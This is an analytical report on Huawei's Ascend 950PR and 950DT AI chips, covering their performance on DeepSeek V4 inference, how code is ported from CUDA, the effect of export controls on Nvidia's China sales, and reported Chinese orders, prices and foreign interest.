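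The H20 can't do FP4 arithmetic, but it can still benefit from FP4 weights. DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with both FP8 and FP4 weights. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running it on H20s in a mixed format that keeps the weights in MXFP4 and calculates in FP8. Like the Atlas 350, the H20 then reads half as many bytes per weight as it would with FP8 weights, and decode speed depends mainly on how many bytes the chip reads. The Atlas 350's faster FP4 arithmetic helps in prefill, provided that the model still gives good answers when its intermediate results are also in four bits.

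TrendForce also relays a claim from the Chinese site Mydrivers that the 950PR is up to 60% faster than the H20 at multimodal generation. Image and video generators usually process a whole picture at each step, so this work resembles prefill and should suit the chip. Even so, the claimed maximum of 1.6 times the H20's speed is far below 2.87 times. Because the Atlas 350 also draws more power, its FP16 arithmetic per watt is only about 1.9 times the H20's.

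The 950PR has a little under half the H100's FP8 speed and bandwidth, so the two chips have nearly the same number of operations per byte. Operators use the H100 for both prefill and decode, so this ratio alone does not make the 950PR a prefill chip. But its bandwidth is low for a large accelerator, and it takes two 950PRs to match one H100 in decode. Huawei also has a better decode chip in the same series.

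Nvidia's closest equivalent is the RTX Pro 6000, a card that uses graphics memory instead of HBM. It has about the same bandwidth as the 950PR, slightly more arithmetic speed and 96 GB of memory. If Epoch AI is right about HiBL 1.0, both companies have paired a fast processor with cheaper memory.

### Tests on the 950PR itself

Independent measurements of the 950PR are scarce, partly because many researchers still work with older chips. *AscendGYM*, for example, a benchmark for optimising Ascend code, appeared in November 2026 and ran on the older 910C.

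The 950PR that Shan and Patel obtained had 28 matrix cores and 128 GB of memory, a combination that Huawei's white paper does not list. They explain that Huawei sorts both its compute dies and its memory by quality and sells several combinations, while Nvidia sorts only the compute dies. Some variants may exist only for testing. Their chip drew 203 W while idle, about a third of the Atlas 350's maximum power.

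In one test, each piece of data held the address of the next, so the chip could not fetch anything in advance. Each access took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the program running and 182 with 56 copies, one for each vector core. With 64 copies, it rose to 391 nanoseconds because eight copies had to wait for a free core. The test used only 16 KB of data, which probably stayed in the on-chip cache, so it shows how access time changes as more copies share the chip but doesn't measure the speed of the HiBL 1.0 memory.

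With a longer chain of addresses, covering 128 MB, the cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, one for each compute die. The time a core waits for a given piece of data therefore depends on which die it is on.

DeepSeek has published speeds for attention on the Ascend 950 as part of its FlashMLA library. *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, reports that the attention routine reaches 425 TFLOPS in prefill, or 98.5% of the hardware's limit, and 372 TFLOPS in decode, or 86.1%. Both percentages imply a limit of about 432 TFLOPS, which is the FP16 speed of 32 matrix cores. The article does not specify whether the figures are for the 950PR or the 950DT, both of which come with 32 cores.

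These results show that a skilled team can get nearly all of the matrix cores' speed out of a 950. The decode figure is high because many parallel calculations in V4's attention share the same KV cache entries, so the chip does a lot of work on each byte. But a test of attention alone leaves out the time the chip spends reading weights for the rest of the model and exchanging data with other chips.

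### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

Huawei said within hours of V4's release in April that both the 950PR and the 950DT could run it, Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Part of DeepSeek's own service has run on Huawei chips since the day of the release, according to Shan and colleagues. They found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software worked properly with V4 at launch. On AMD's MI355X, users at first got one or two tokens a second.

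Customers without DeepSeek's engineers may find the chip harder to use. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran two versions of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on 16 of the older Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used inference program, and turn off several speed optimizations that caused errors. Under sustained load, faults in the chips' cores sometimes stopped the service. These tests used the previous generation of chips, and one involved an unusual model that also processes images, so they point to possible software problems but don't show how fast the 950 is.

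DeepSeek's technical report gives a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times for V4 on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The gain comes from a new routine that overlaps the experts' calculations with the traffic between chips. DeepSeek compared the routine with slower code on the same hardware, so the figures don't support the conclusion in zerofuturetech's *DeepSeek V4* that the two platforms perform equally well.

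The same article gives 4,700 tokens a second per card for V4-Pro on an "Ascend 950", with inputs of 8,000 tokens and a latency of 20 milliseconds. The latency is presumably the time per output token, which would mean that each user gets 50 tokens a second and each chip serves about 94 users at once. But Shan and colleagues note that Huawei's benchmarks give the time per decode step, and with multi-token prediction a step can produce more than one token. To work out the speed each user gets, operators have to multiply the number of steps per second by the number of tokens that their own users' requests yield per step.

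### V4.1 Flash in production

The most detailed figures come from DeepSeek's 1 December 2026 release of DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes them as a two-hour snapshot of real traffic. DeepSeek measured them on the 950DT, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

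| Measure | Result on the 950DT |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Prefill per card, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens per second |
| Prefill per card, with cached tokens | 929,600 tokens per second |

The high cache rate explains how the system can answer a prompt of nearly 100,000 tokens in about a quarter of a second. In agent work and long chats, each request repeats most of the previous one, and DeepSeek keeps the KV cache for the repeated part. The average request contains only about 2,760 new tokens, which one card can process in about 0.11 seconds at full speed. The figure of 929,600 tokens a second is the speed for new tokens divided by their 2.8% share of the input, so a customer whose prompts are all different should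 expect 26,030. The output speed of 137.9 tokens a second is for one stream, although 凤凰网's headline gives it as the speed of a whole card, which serves many streams.

DeepSeek has not published the same measurements for the 950PR, but the chip shares its compute design with the 950DT, which allows a rough estimate. With the same number of cores, its prefill speed should be similar, or somewhat lower where the chip has to read long caches. In decode, a stream would probably run at between about 55 tokens a second, if memory bandwidth accounted for all of the time, and 138, if it accounted for none. DeepSeek used the 950DT for prefill as well, so there are no DeepSeek figures for the 950PR doing prefill, the job Huawei designed it for.

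Chinese reports also compare the 950DT with an unnamed rival, probably an Nvidia Blackwell chip, since DeepInfer supports that generation too. With few users, a single stream on the 950DT reaches 332 tokens a second, or 94% of the rival's speed, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). Under full load, the 950DT reaches 33% of the rival's throughput in prefill and 42% in decode. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributor's article on a Chinese technology site, shows the gap growing from 7% with eight users to 64% with 256.

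One would expect this pattern from a smaller chip. With few users, fixed delays such as passing messages between chips probably take up much of each step, and these are similar on both systems. As users are added, speed depends mainly on the limits of the hardware.

The 钛媒体 article puts the 950DT at 17.9% of the rival's rated arithmetic speed but 36.9% of its measured performance, and attributes the difference to software. Memory bandwidth is at least as good an explanation for decode. The 950DT has half the 8 TB/s that Epoch AI lists for Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell chip, so reaching 42% of the rival's decode throughput is slightly less than the hardware would suggest. The software explanation fits prefill better, because there the 950DT does nearly twice as well as its arithmetic rating implies. That suggests the code for the rival leaves more of that chip's speed unused. Epoch AI had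 expected a wider gap in practice than on paper, because Nvidia's software is more mature.

At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a 950DT generates 117.9 yuan of revenue an hour and the rival 318.1. Tokens from both chips sell at the same price, so the 950DT generates less revenue because it produces fewer tokens. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) mistakenly presents the lower figure as a cost advantage. The 950DT would be cheaper per token only if an hour of its use, including power and the rest of the system, cost less than 37% as much as an hour of the rival's.

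MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, has published a more favorable result. It reports that its M4 model runs at 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But the comparison uses different models. M4 saves scarce chip memory by moving its KV cache to solid-state drives, and a model that needs less memory per user can make up for a slower chip. To compare the chips themselves, MiniMax would also have to run M4 on the GB300.

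## Why did Chinese technology companies turn to this chip?

China's largest internet companies bought few of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, so if Huawei did earn $7.5 billion from AI chips that year, most of it presumably came from other customers. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (27 March 2026), Huawei struggled to persuade big private firms to adopt its 910C chip in large quantities, even though the government was urging companies to use domestic chips. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that customers' tests of the 950PR had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it.

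Those two people, and a third who knew of the companies' plans, said the companies turned to the chip because it was more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software and had better response speeds. But they acknowledged it offered only a small improvement in raw computing power over the 910C. They also said the chip used traditional DDR memory and only the more expensive version had HBM. This description of the memory supports Epoch AI's view of HiBL 1.0.

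Any gain in computing power over the 910C depends on the number format. Tom's Hardware puts the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 linked 910Cs, at roughly 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 780 TFLOPS per chip. The 950PR reaches 919 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) but only 486 in 16-bit (FP16). A customer replacing the 910C would gain about 18% by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but lose almost 40% by staying with 16-bit.

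The better response speeds probably also depend on shorter number formats. The 910C reads 3.2 TB/s from memory, or 1.6 trillion 16-bit weights a second. The 950PR has half the bandwidth, so it reads the same number of weights in FP8 and twice as many in FP4. It would generate answers faster than a 910C only if the model's weights take up much less space on it. Faster prefill and better software are other possible explanations. Reuters did not report measurements from the tests or name the models customers ran.

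Some versions of the story, including RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), omitted the 910C's weak sales and the small gain in computing power.

### What "closer to CUDA" means

A CUDA programmer writes a kernel, a function that runs on the accelerator, and launches many copies of it as threads. The threads come in blocks, and those in the same block can share fast on-chip memory. To add two lists of a million numbers, the programmer writes a kernel that adds one pair and launches 3,907 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread calculates which pair to add from its block number and its position in the block. The last 192 threads have no pair to add, so they do nothing. Earlier Ascend chips required SIMD code for the same task.

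CANN Next, the new generation of Huawei's software, lets developers write code for Ascend chips in a style like CUDA's. Zuhair writes in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers* that it offers thread blocks, warps and kernel launches like CUDA's, which run on the 950's SIMT hardware. Developers still have to port their source code, because CANN Next can't run finished CUDA software.

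Zuhair adds that thread counts and block sizes are tuned for Huawei's chips. This matters because, for example, a core on a recent Nvidia data-center chip running 1,024 threads can give each thread 64 registers, while a vector core of the 950 can give each only 32. On the 950, a kernel that needs all 64 would have to run with fewer threads or keep some of its data in slower memory.

The amount of work therefore varies with the kind of code:

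| Existing Nvidia code | What moving it to the 950PR involves |
|---|---|
| A model written in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models | Few changes, if Huawei's add-on supports every operation in the model |
| Calls to Nvidia's ready-made routines | Replacing each with its CANN counterpart and checking the results |
| CUDA kernels that collect scattered data | Porting them to SIMT and retuning the threads and blocks |
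| Tuned kernels for matrix multiplication and attention | Rewriting them for Ascend's matrix cores and data paths |
| Code that moves data between chips | Adapting it to UnifiedBus and Huawei's communication software |

Zuhair's description of CANN Next as a set of "near-drop-in replacements" fits the third row but not the fourth, which covers the code that does most of a language model's arithmetic. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes one example, an attention kernel that splits a long text among several cores. The cores combine their results through distributed shared memory, an Nvidia feature that lets them read each other's fast memory. A developer moving this kernel to Ascend would have to combine the results another way.

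DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialized kernels in TileLang, a language in which programmers describe operations on blocks of data and leave many hardware details to a compiler. This code should be easier to move to Ascend chips than handwritten CUDA, because an Ascend compiler can fill in the details specific to those chips.

Companies that only want to run models have less code to convert. Running a model, called inference, needs only a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, and DeepSeek had to write separate routines to make that pass give identical results every time. A company can therefore move its inference to Huawei first and keep training on Nvidia.

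### DeepSeek V4

Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's V4 has up to 1 trillion parameters, with about 37 billion active for each token. But DeepSeek's report gives 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active for V4-Pro, and 284 billion with 13 billion active for V4-Flash. The weights of the experts that tokens are routed to are stored in FP4. The KV cache is mostly in FP8, with a small part in BF16.

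Holding such a model in memory takes many accelerators. V4-Pro's parameters take up 800 GB at four bits each, which requires at least eight Atlas 350 cards, or at least fifteen at eight bits. Each token uses only about 3% of the parameters, but the next token may use different experts, so a cloud company has to keep all of them in memory.

V4's small KV cache suits the 950PR because it leaves the chip much less to read for each new token. For a one-million-token text, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of the one in DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. The FP4 weights also reduce reading, but they don't let the chip use its full FP4 speed. V4 multiplies FP4 weights by FP8 numbers, and DeepSeek notes that existing hardware does this no faster than it multiplies two FP8 numbers. V4's small number of active parameters is a more doubtful match, although Tom's Hardware argues that it suits the chip.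 It reduces the arithmetic, which the chip does well, and leaves memory as the main limit.

According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 to optimize for the model, but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same access. Huawei's engineers worked directly with DeepSeek before the release, and Huawei said its full range of SuperPoD systems could run V4 on the first day. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered V4 within hours of its release, though this doesn't show which chips they used.

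Same-day support removed much of the risk for potential buyers. With earlier models, a company that bought Ascend chips might have waited weeks for working software or paid its own engineers to write it. Now it could expect a leading open model to run on the chips on the day it was released.

But V4 also worked with Nvidia's software at launch. Tom's Hardware describes the model as optimized for Ascend "rather than for Nvidia's CUDA ecosystem", but DeepSeek reports testing its method for overlapping calculation and communication on both Ascend and Nvidia chips, and the version of that code it published with the report was for CUDA. V4 therefore reduced Huawei's disadvantage without giving customers a reason to avoid Nvidia.

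The first bulk orders came before V4's release, so its success can explain only the later ones, though some customers may have ordered in anticipation. The large internet companies contacted Huawei about new orders in the days after the release. Tom's Hardware attributes the surge in demand largely to V4. It reports that the collaboration led Chinese cloud companies to bring purchases forward, and that the 950PR's price rose by about 20%.

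### Why Nvidia could not fill the demand

Chinese technology companies wanted more accelerators of any kind in 2026. Reuters reported in March that demand for inference in China was surging as companies moved from developing models to using them, and that the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had accelerated the trend. Nvidia, the usual supplier, could sell very little to Chinese companies.

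Nvidia first responded to the October 2022 export controls with the A800 and H800, two chips modified to comply. The US government tightened the rules in October 2023 and barred those chips too, so Nvidia designed the H20. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20, which halted sales, and that summer it agreed to grant licenses. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

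Sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 also stalled. President Trump agreed in late 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications individually. It approved ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. According to Tom's Hardware, however, American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. A company could not follow both rules, and by early May Nvidia had not delivered any H200s.

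Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a podcast interview, "In China, we have now dropped to zero," referring to new sales of AI accelerators. Huang was criticizing the US controls and had an interest in stressing the damage. But Nvidia's annual filing also described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center computing market, and its outlook assumed no revenue from that market. Chinese companies still had Nvidia chips from earlier years and could rent others abroad.

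China eased its restrictions on H200 purchases slightly in the summer. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Officials thus favored domestic chips for inference, the 950PR's main market, while making an exception for training, which those chips did less well.

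Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). One of AsiaOne's sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November.

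Two of the sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's results. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either the stockpile is much smaller or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sales.

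On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no such sales, so as of December 2026 the H200 is again not a regular source of supply.

Renting is also becoming harder. Chinese companies that cannot legally buy advanced Nvidia chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In mid-November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule limits chip sales to third-party data centers and extends license requirements to five more countries. The rule came too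 late to influence the orders behind Huawei's May forecast, but it could add to demand for Huawei's chips in 2027.

### Did buyers want the chip or have no other choice?

The companies that ordered the 950PR had passed over the 910C despite pressure from Beijing, so that pressure alone cannot explain the orders. The good test results and improved software suggest that they saw the 950PR as a better product. But Nvidia's chips also became harder to get between 2025 and 2026, so comparing the two years cannot show how much each factor contributed. Reuters attributed the favorable comments in March to unnamed people and did not disclose whether they worked for Huawei or its customers.

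Chinese technology companies still placed large orders with Nvidia when they could. In October, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report, described orders by the three companies for more than three million RTX PRO 5500s. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that complies with US export rules and is less powerful than Nvidia's data-center chips. The orders were worth almost three times Huawei's 2026 AI chip revenue forecast.

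The orders probably overstate what the companies expected to receive. One source said Nvidia had told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of the cards they requested. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 of the three million cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. The orders also do not prove that the companies preferred these cards to the 950PR. Huawei could not meet demand either, so a company short of computing power had good reason to order from both.

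Prices on the unofficial market are clearer evidence of a preference for Nvidia. By the end of October, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That works out to at least 750,000 yuan per chip, including the server's other components, which is more than ten times the reported price of a 950PR card. The H200 has about twice the 950PR's FP8 speed and three times its memory bandwidth. Anyone who paid that price must have valued more than speed and bandwidth, most likely the H200's suitability for training and its software.

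The preference for Nvidia chips is strongest in training. Leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Modest numbers of Nvidia's most advanced chips still reach China through smuggling, according to the same report. Developers can do some training on Huawei's hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, covers post-training of V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD. This stage, which refines a model after its main training, is a much smaller job than training a leading model from scratch.

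Eric Xu said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Because the US and Chinese governments both restrict Nvidia's sales, his claim is weak evidence of which chips customers would choose in an open market.

Companies needed Chinese accelerators because Nvidia chips were in short supply, but they had options besides Huawei. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $21 billion for Chinese suppliers in 2026 leaves about $9 billion for Huawei's domestic competitors. Many companies probably chose the 950PR mainly for its closer resemblance to CUDA, its early support for V4, and Huawei's plan to deliver hundreds of thousands of chips within the year.

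## Who ordered the chip, how many and at what price?

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders for the 950PR before DeepSeek released V4, according to The Information. Five people with direct knowledge of the purchases told the site that Chinese technology giants, including these three, had ordered "hundreds of thousands of units" in total, which could mean 200,000 chips or 900,000. The number each company ordered is unknown, and the total may include orders from other companies.

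Reuters gave no quantities for the plans and inquiries that it reported in March and April.

### ByteDance's 40 billion yuan

The press has reported a spending figure for only one of the three, ByteDance. TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese site Icsmart, wrote on 29 December 2025 that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. The Deep Dive later wrote that ByteDance had "committed" this money, but the original report described only a plan.

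The sum is for Ascend chips in general. Icsmart's sources expected the first deliveries soon, from an initial order worth tens of billions of yuan. Huawei first sent out 950PR samples in January and began mass production no earlier than March, so any large delivery around the New Year must have been older chips, most likely the 910C. But Reuters' industry sources said big private companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large quantities. So either the first deliveries came later than Icsmart's sources expected, or ByteDance was less reluctant than the others.

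At 50,000 yuan each, the price Reuters reported in March, 40 billion yuan would buy 800,000 950PRs, more than Huawei planned to ship to all its customers in 2026. ByteDance probably meant to spend part of the money on other Ascend models, or on complete servers, in which the chips are only part of the cost, so the sum can't be converted into a number of 950PRs.

Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chip designer smaller than Huawei, has also supplied ByteDance with GPUs this year, according to a Reuters report cited in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

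### Other buyers

4Paradigm, a Hong Kong-listed company that sells AI software to businesses, has agreed to buy more than 1 billion yuan of Ascend 950 chips, according to Daily News' *4Paradigm Orders Over 1 Billion RMB of Huawei Ascend 950 AI Chips*. The article lists no references and does not specify whether the chips are 950PRs or 950DTs. At the 950PR price reported in the autumn, 80,000 yuan, 1 billion yuan would buy 12,500 950PRs.

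An order of that size is plausible for 4Paradigm, which made capital investments of 2.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The company, now called Phancy Group, also announced a share sale expected to raise about $199 million, according to The Bamboo Works' *Phancy Group raises $200 million for computing power expansion*. It plans to spend about 80% of that, or roughly 1.1 billion yuan, on AI computing infrastructure. But it describes the hardware only as "heterogeneous GPUs", a mix of different chips, so the share sale does not confirm a purchase from Huawei.

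Two of Reuters' sources said that cloud companies and GPU rental firms, which they did not name, were also "scrambling to place orders" in late April. Some of this demand may overlap with that of the internet companies. For example, if ByteDance asked Huawei for 10,000 chips and a rental firm ordered another 10,000, hoping to rent them to ByteDance, Huawei would see demand for 20,000 chips although ByteDance needed only 10,000.

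Huawei uses some of its chips itself. Its cloud division rents out computing time on the 910C-based CloudMatrix 384, according to Lockwood's reference page on Ascend hardware. If the division installs 950PRs for the same purpose, fewer will be left for other customers, even without an outside order. The number it has taken is unknown.

The table lists the reported purchases and plans.

| Buyer | Date of report | Quantity or value | Source | Status |
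|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 29 December 2025 | Over 40 billion yuan of Ascend chips, models not specified | TechNode | Planned |
| ByteDance, Alibaba | 27 March 2026 | Unknown | Reuters | Planned |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and possibly others | Some weeks before V4's release in late April 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of 950PRs in total | The Information | Ordered |
| ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba | 29 April 2026 | Unknown | Reuters | Asking about new orders |
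| Unnamed cloud and GPU-rental companies | 29 April 2026 | Unknown | Reuters | Trying to order |
| 4Paradigm | Second half of 2026 | Over 1 billion yuan of Ascend 950 chips, PR or DT not specified | Daily News | Reported as agreed |

None of these reports includes confirmation from a buyer or describes a delivery of 950PRs to a named customer. Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba did not reply to Reuters in March, and all three, along with Tencent, did not respond in April. DeepSeek has published results from Ascend chips that serve its users, but those chips were 950DTs.

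The list is almost certainly incomplete. China's telecom operators, state-backed data centres and state-owned banks usually buy equipment through public tenders, so articles based on unnamed insiders at internet companies would not cover their purchases. If the reported $7.5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2025 is right, Huawei already had large customers before the internet companies placed their orders, and some of those customers have probably also ordered the 950PR. Tender documents would also be better evidence than most of the reports in the table, because they usually name the buyer and often give the quantity and price.

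### The plan to ship 750,000 chips

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, two people told Reuters in March. That is a supply target, and the known orders are too vague to compare with it. The "hundreds of thousands" of chips ordered before V4's release could mean, for example, 300,000, which is 40% of the planned supply, or 900,000, which is 20% more than Huawei planned to ship. Reuters wrote in late April that output would probably fall short of demand, but gave no figure for demand.

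Later articles reported the shipment plan as a production target. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that Huawei was aiming for "production of roughly 750,000" chips. Shipments and production can differ considerably in a year when production is growing quickly, because chips finished in December may not reach customers until January or later.

It is also unclear which chips the plan includes. Reuters' sources described a 950PR with ordinary memory and a "premium version" with faster memory. If their figure of 750,000 includes both, Huawei plans to make fewer of the ordinary version. Whether it can make 750,000 chips depends on its chip and memory suppliers.

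### Prices

In March, Reuters' sources expected the 950PR to cost around 50,000 yuan ($6,900) per card and the premium version around 70,000 yuan. The cheaper version used DDR memory and the premium one used HBM. Huawei calls the version with faster memory the 950DT, so the higher price was probably for that chip, not the 950PR. An RTHK photo caption merged the two prices, giving the cost of the 950PR as "between 50,000 and 70,000 yuan".

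The word "card" is also ambiguous. It can mean a plug-in card such as the Atlas 350, but the Chinese industry often uses it for any accelerator, including those built into large systems. For instance, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026), a newspaper report from an AI conference in Shanghai, describes a Huawei SuperPoD as 1,024 linked "NPU cards". So Reuters' price was probably for one accelerator, whatever its form.

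Also in March, Tom's Hardware cited a price of 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) for the Atlas 350, from the website BigGo Finance. That is more than twice Reuters' price, even though the Atlas 350 uses the slower, 28-core version of the 950PR. Neither price comes from Huawei. BigGo Finance may have given the retail price of a single card, while Reuters' sources may have given the price for large customers buying thousands. A finished card also includes a circuit board, power components and a heat sink, and a reseller may add its own margin.

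| Period | Price | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50,000 yuan | One 950PR with DDR memory | Reuters |
| March 2026 | About 70,000 yuan | One premium version with HBM, probably the 950DT | Reuters |
| March 2026 | About 111,000 yuan | One Atlas 350 card | BigGo Finance, cited by Tom's Hardware |
| Weeks before V4's release | Up 20%, starting price not given | One 950PR | The Information |
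| Start of 2026 | About 60,000 yuan | One 950PR | Reuters, cited by 虎嗅网 |
| By October 2026 | Over 80,000 yuan | One 950PR | Reuters, cited by 虎嗅网 |

The dollar amounts for the two 950PR prices from March use different exchange rates, so it is safer to compare prices in yuan.

#### How the price rose

The Information reported the 20% increase weeks before V4's release, and its five sources attributed it to bulk orders that companies placed in preparation for the model. V4 may well have caused the increase, but only because buyers expected the model. Several articles instead present the increase as a result of the release itself, and Tom's Hardware attributes it to the demand that followed.

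By October, the 950PR's price had risen further, to more than 80,000 yuan from about 60,000 at the start of the year, according to a Reuters report cited by 虎嗅网. The starting price doesn't match the 50,000 yuan that Reuters' sources gave in March. A 20% increase would bring 50,000 yuan to 60,000, so the "start of the year" price may date from April, after the first increase. The chip hardly had a market price in January, because Huawei was only sending out samples. Another possible explanation is China's 13% value-added tax, which would raise 50,000 yuan to 56,500.

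The price of the 950PR rose by at least 33% or at least 60% within the year, depending on which starting price is right. An order for 10,000 chips would have cost 500 million yuan at the March price and more than 800 million in October. Companies that ordered early may have paid the lower price if their contracts fixed it, but the terms are not public.

According to 虎嗅网, prices rose mainly because HBM became more expensive, and other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, also changed their prices. This explanation fits the 950DT, whose quoted prices rose by 20% to 50% in two months. It fits the 950PR less well if, as Reuters' sources and Epoch AI believe, that chip does not contain HBM. But a shortage of HBM can spread to other kinds of memory, because manufacturers that make more HBM have less capacity for them. Huawei could also charge more because it had more customers than chips.

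#### Chips and complete systems

None of these prices includes the rest of a server. A complete system costs much more per chip, because the buyer also pays for ordinary processors, network equipment, cabinets and cooling. The CloudMatrix 384 costs $8.2 million, according to Lockwood, or about $21,000 for each of its 384 910C chips. That is three times the price Reuters reported for a 950PR, although the 910C is a different chip and may be priced differently.

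The difference affects any estimate of chip numbers based on a sum of money. ByteDance's $5.6 billion would buy about 800,000 950PRs sold separately at the March price, but only about 260,000 in systems priced like the CloudMatrix 384 per chip. The second number would fit within Huawei's shipment plan.

### Sales outside China

Malaysia has shown more public interest in Ascend chips than any other foreign country, but so far in the 910C rather than the 950PR. In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips. Officials withdrew the statement within a day without explanation. According to Malay Mail (2025), a Huawei spokesman then said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had not bought any. The US government had just warned that using certain Ascend chips, including the 910C, could violate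 its export rules, even outside the United States.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep sensitive national data under its own control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The sources said Malaysia was considering the 910C rather than the more advanced 950 series, which was still in limited production. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese accelerators over American ones.

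The sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. If it spent the entire budget on systems at the CloudMatrix 384's price, it would get about 23,000 chips, or about 3% of the number of 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026. The government was also discussing another tender in which Nvidia could compete, and officials were due to travel to Washington later that month. Malaysia had not announced a supplier as of 8 September, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

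Price was part of the attraction. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) mentions "steep discounts" from Huawei at a time when a worldwide memory shortage was making computing power expensive. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had already sold out there by late August, so Huawei did not need foreign buyers for these chips. The discounts make more sense as a way to gain a first government customer abroad, which could help Huawei win others.

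Huawei was also competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival American bid. The Straits Times reported that Huawei was exploring the Egyptian and Malaysian markets. In July, Uko had reported that the company also planned to enter South Korea. None of these efforts had led to a reported sale of 950PRs.

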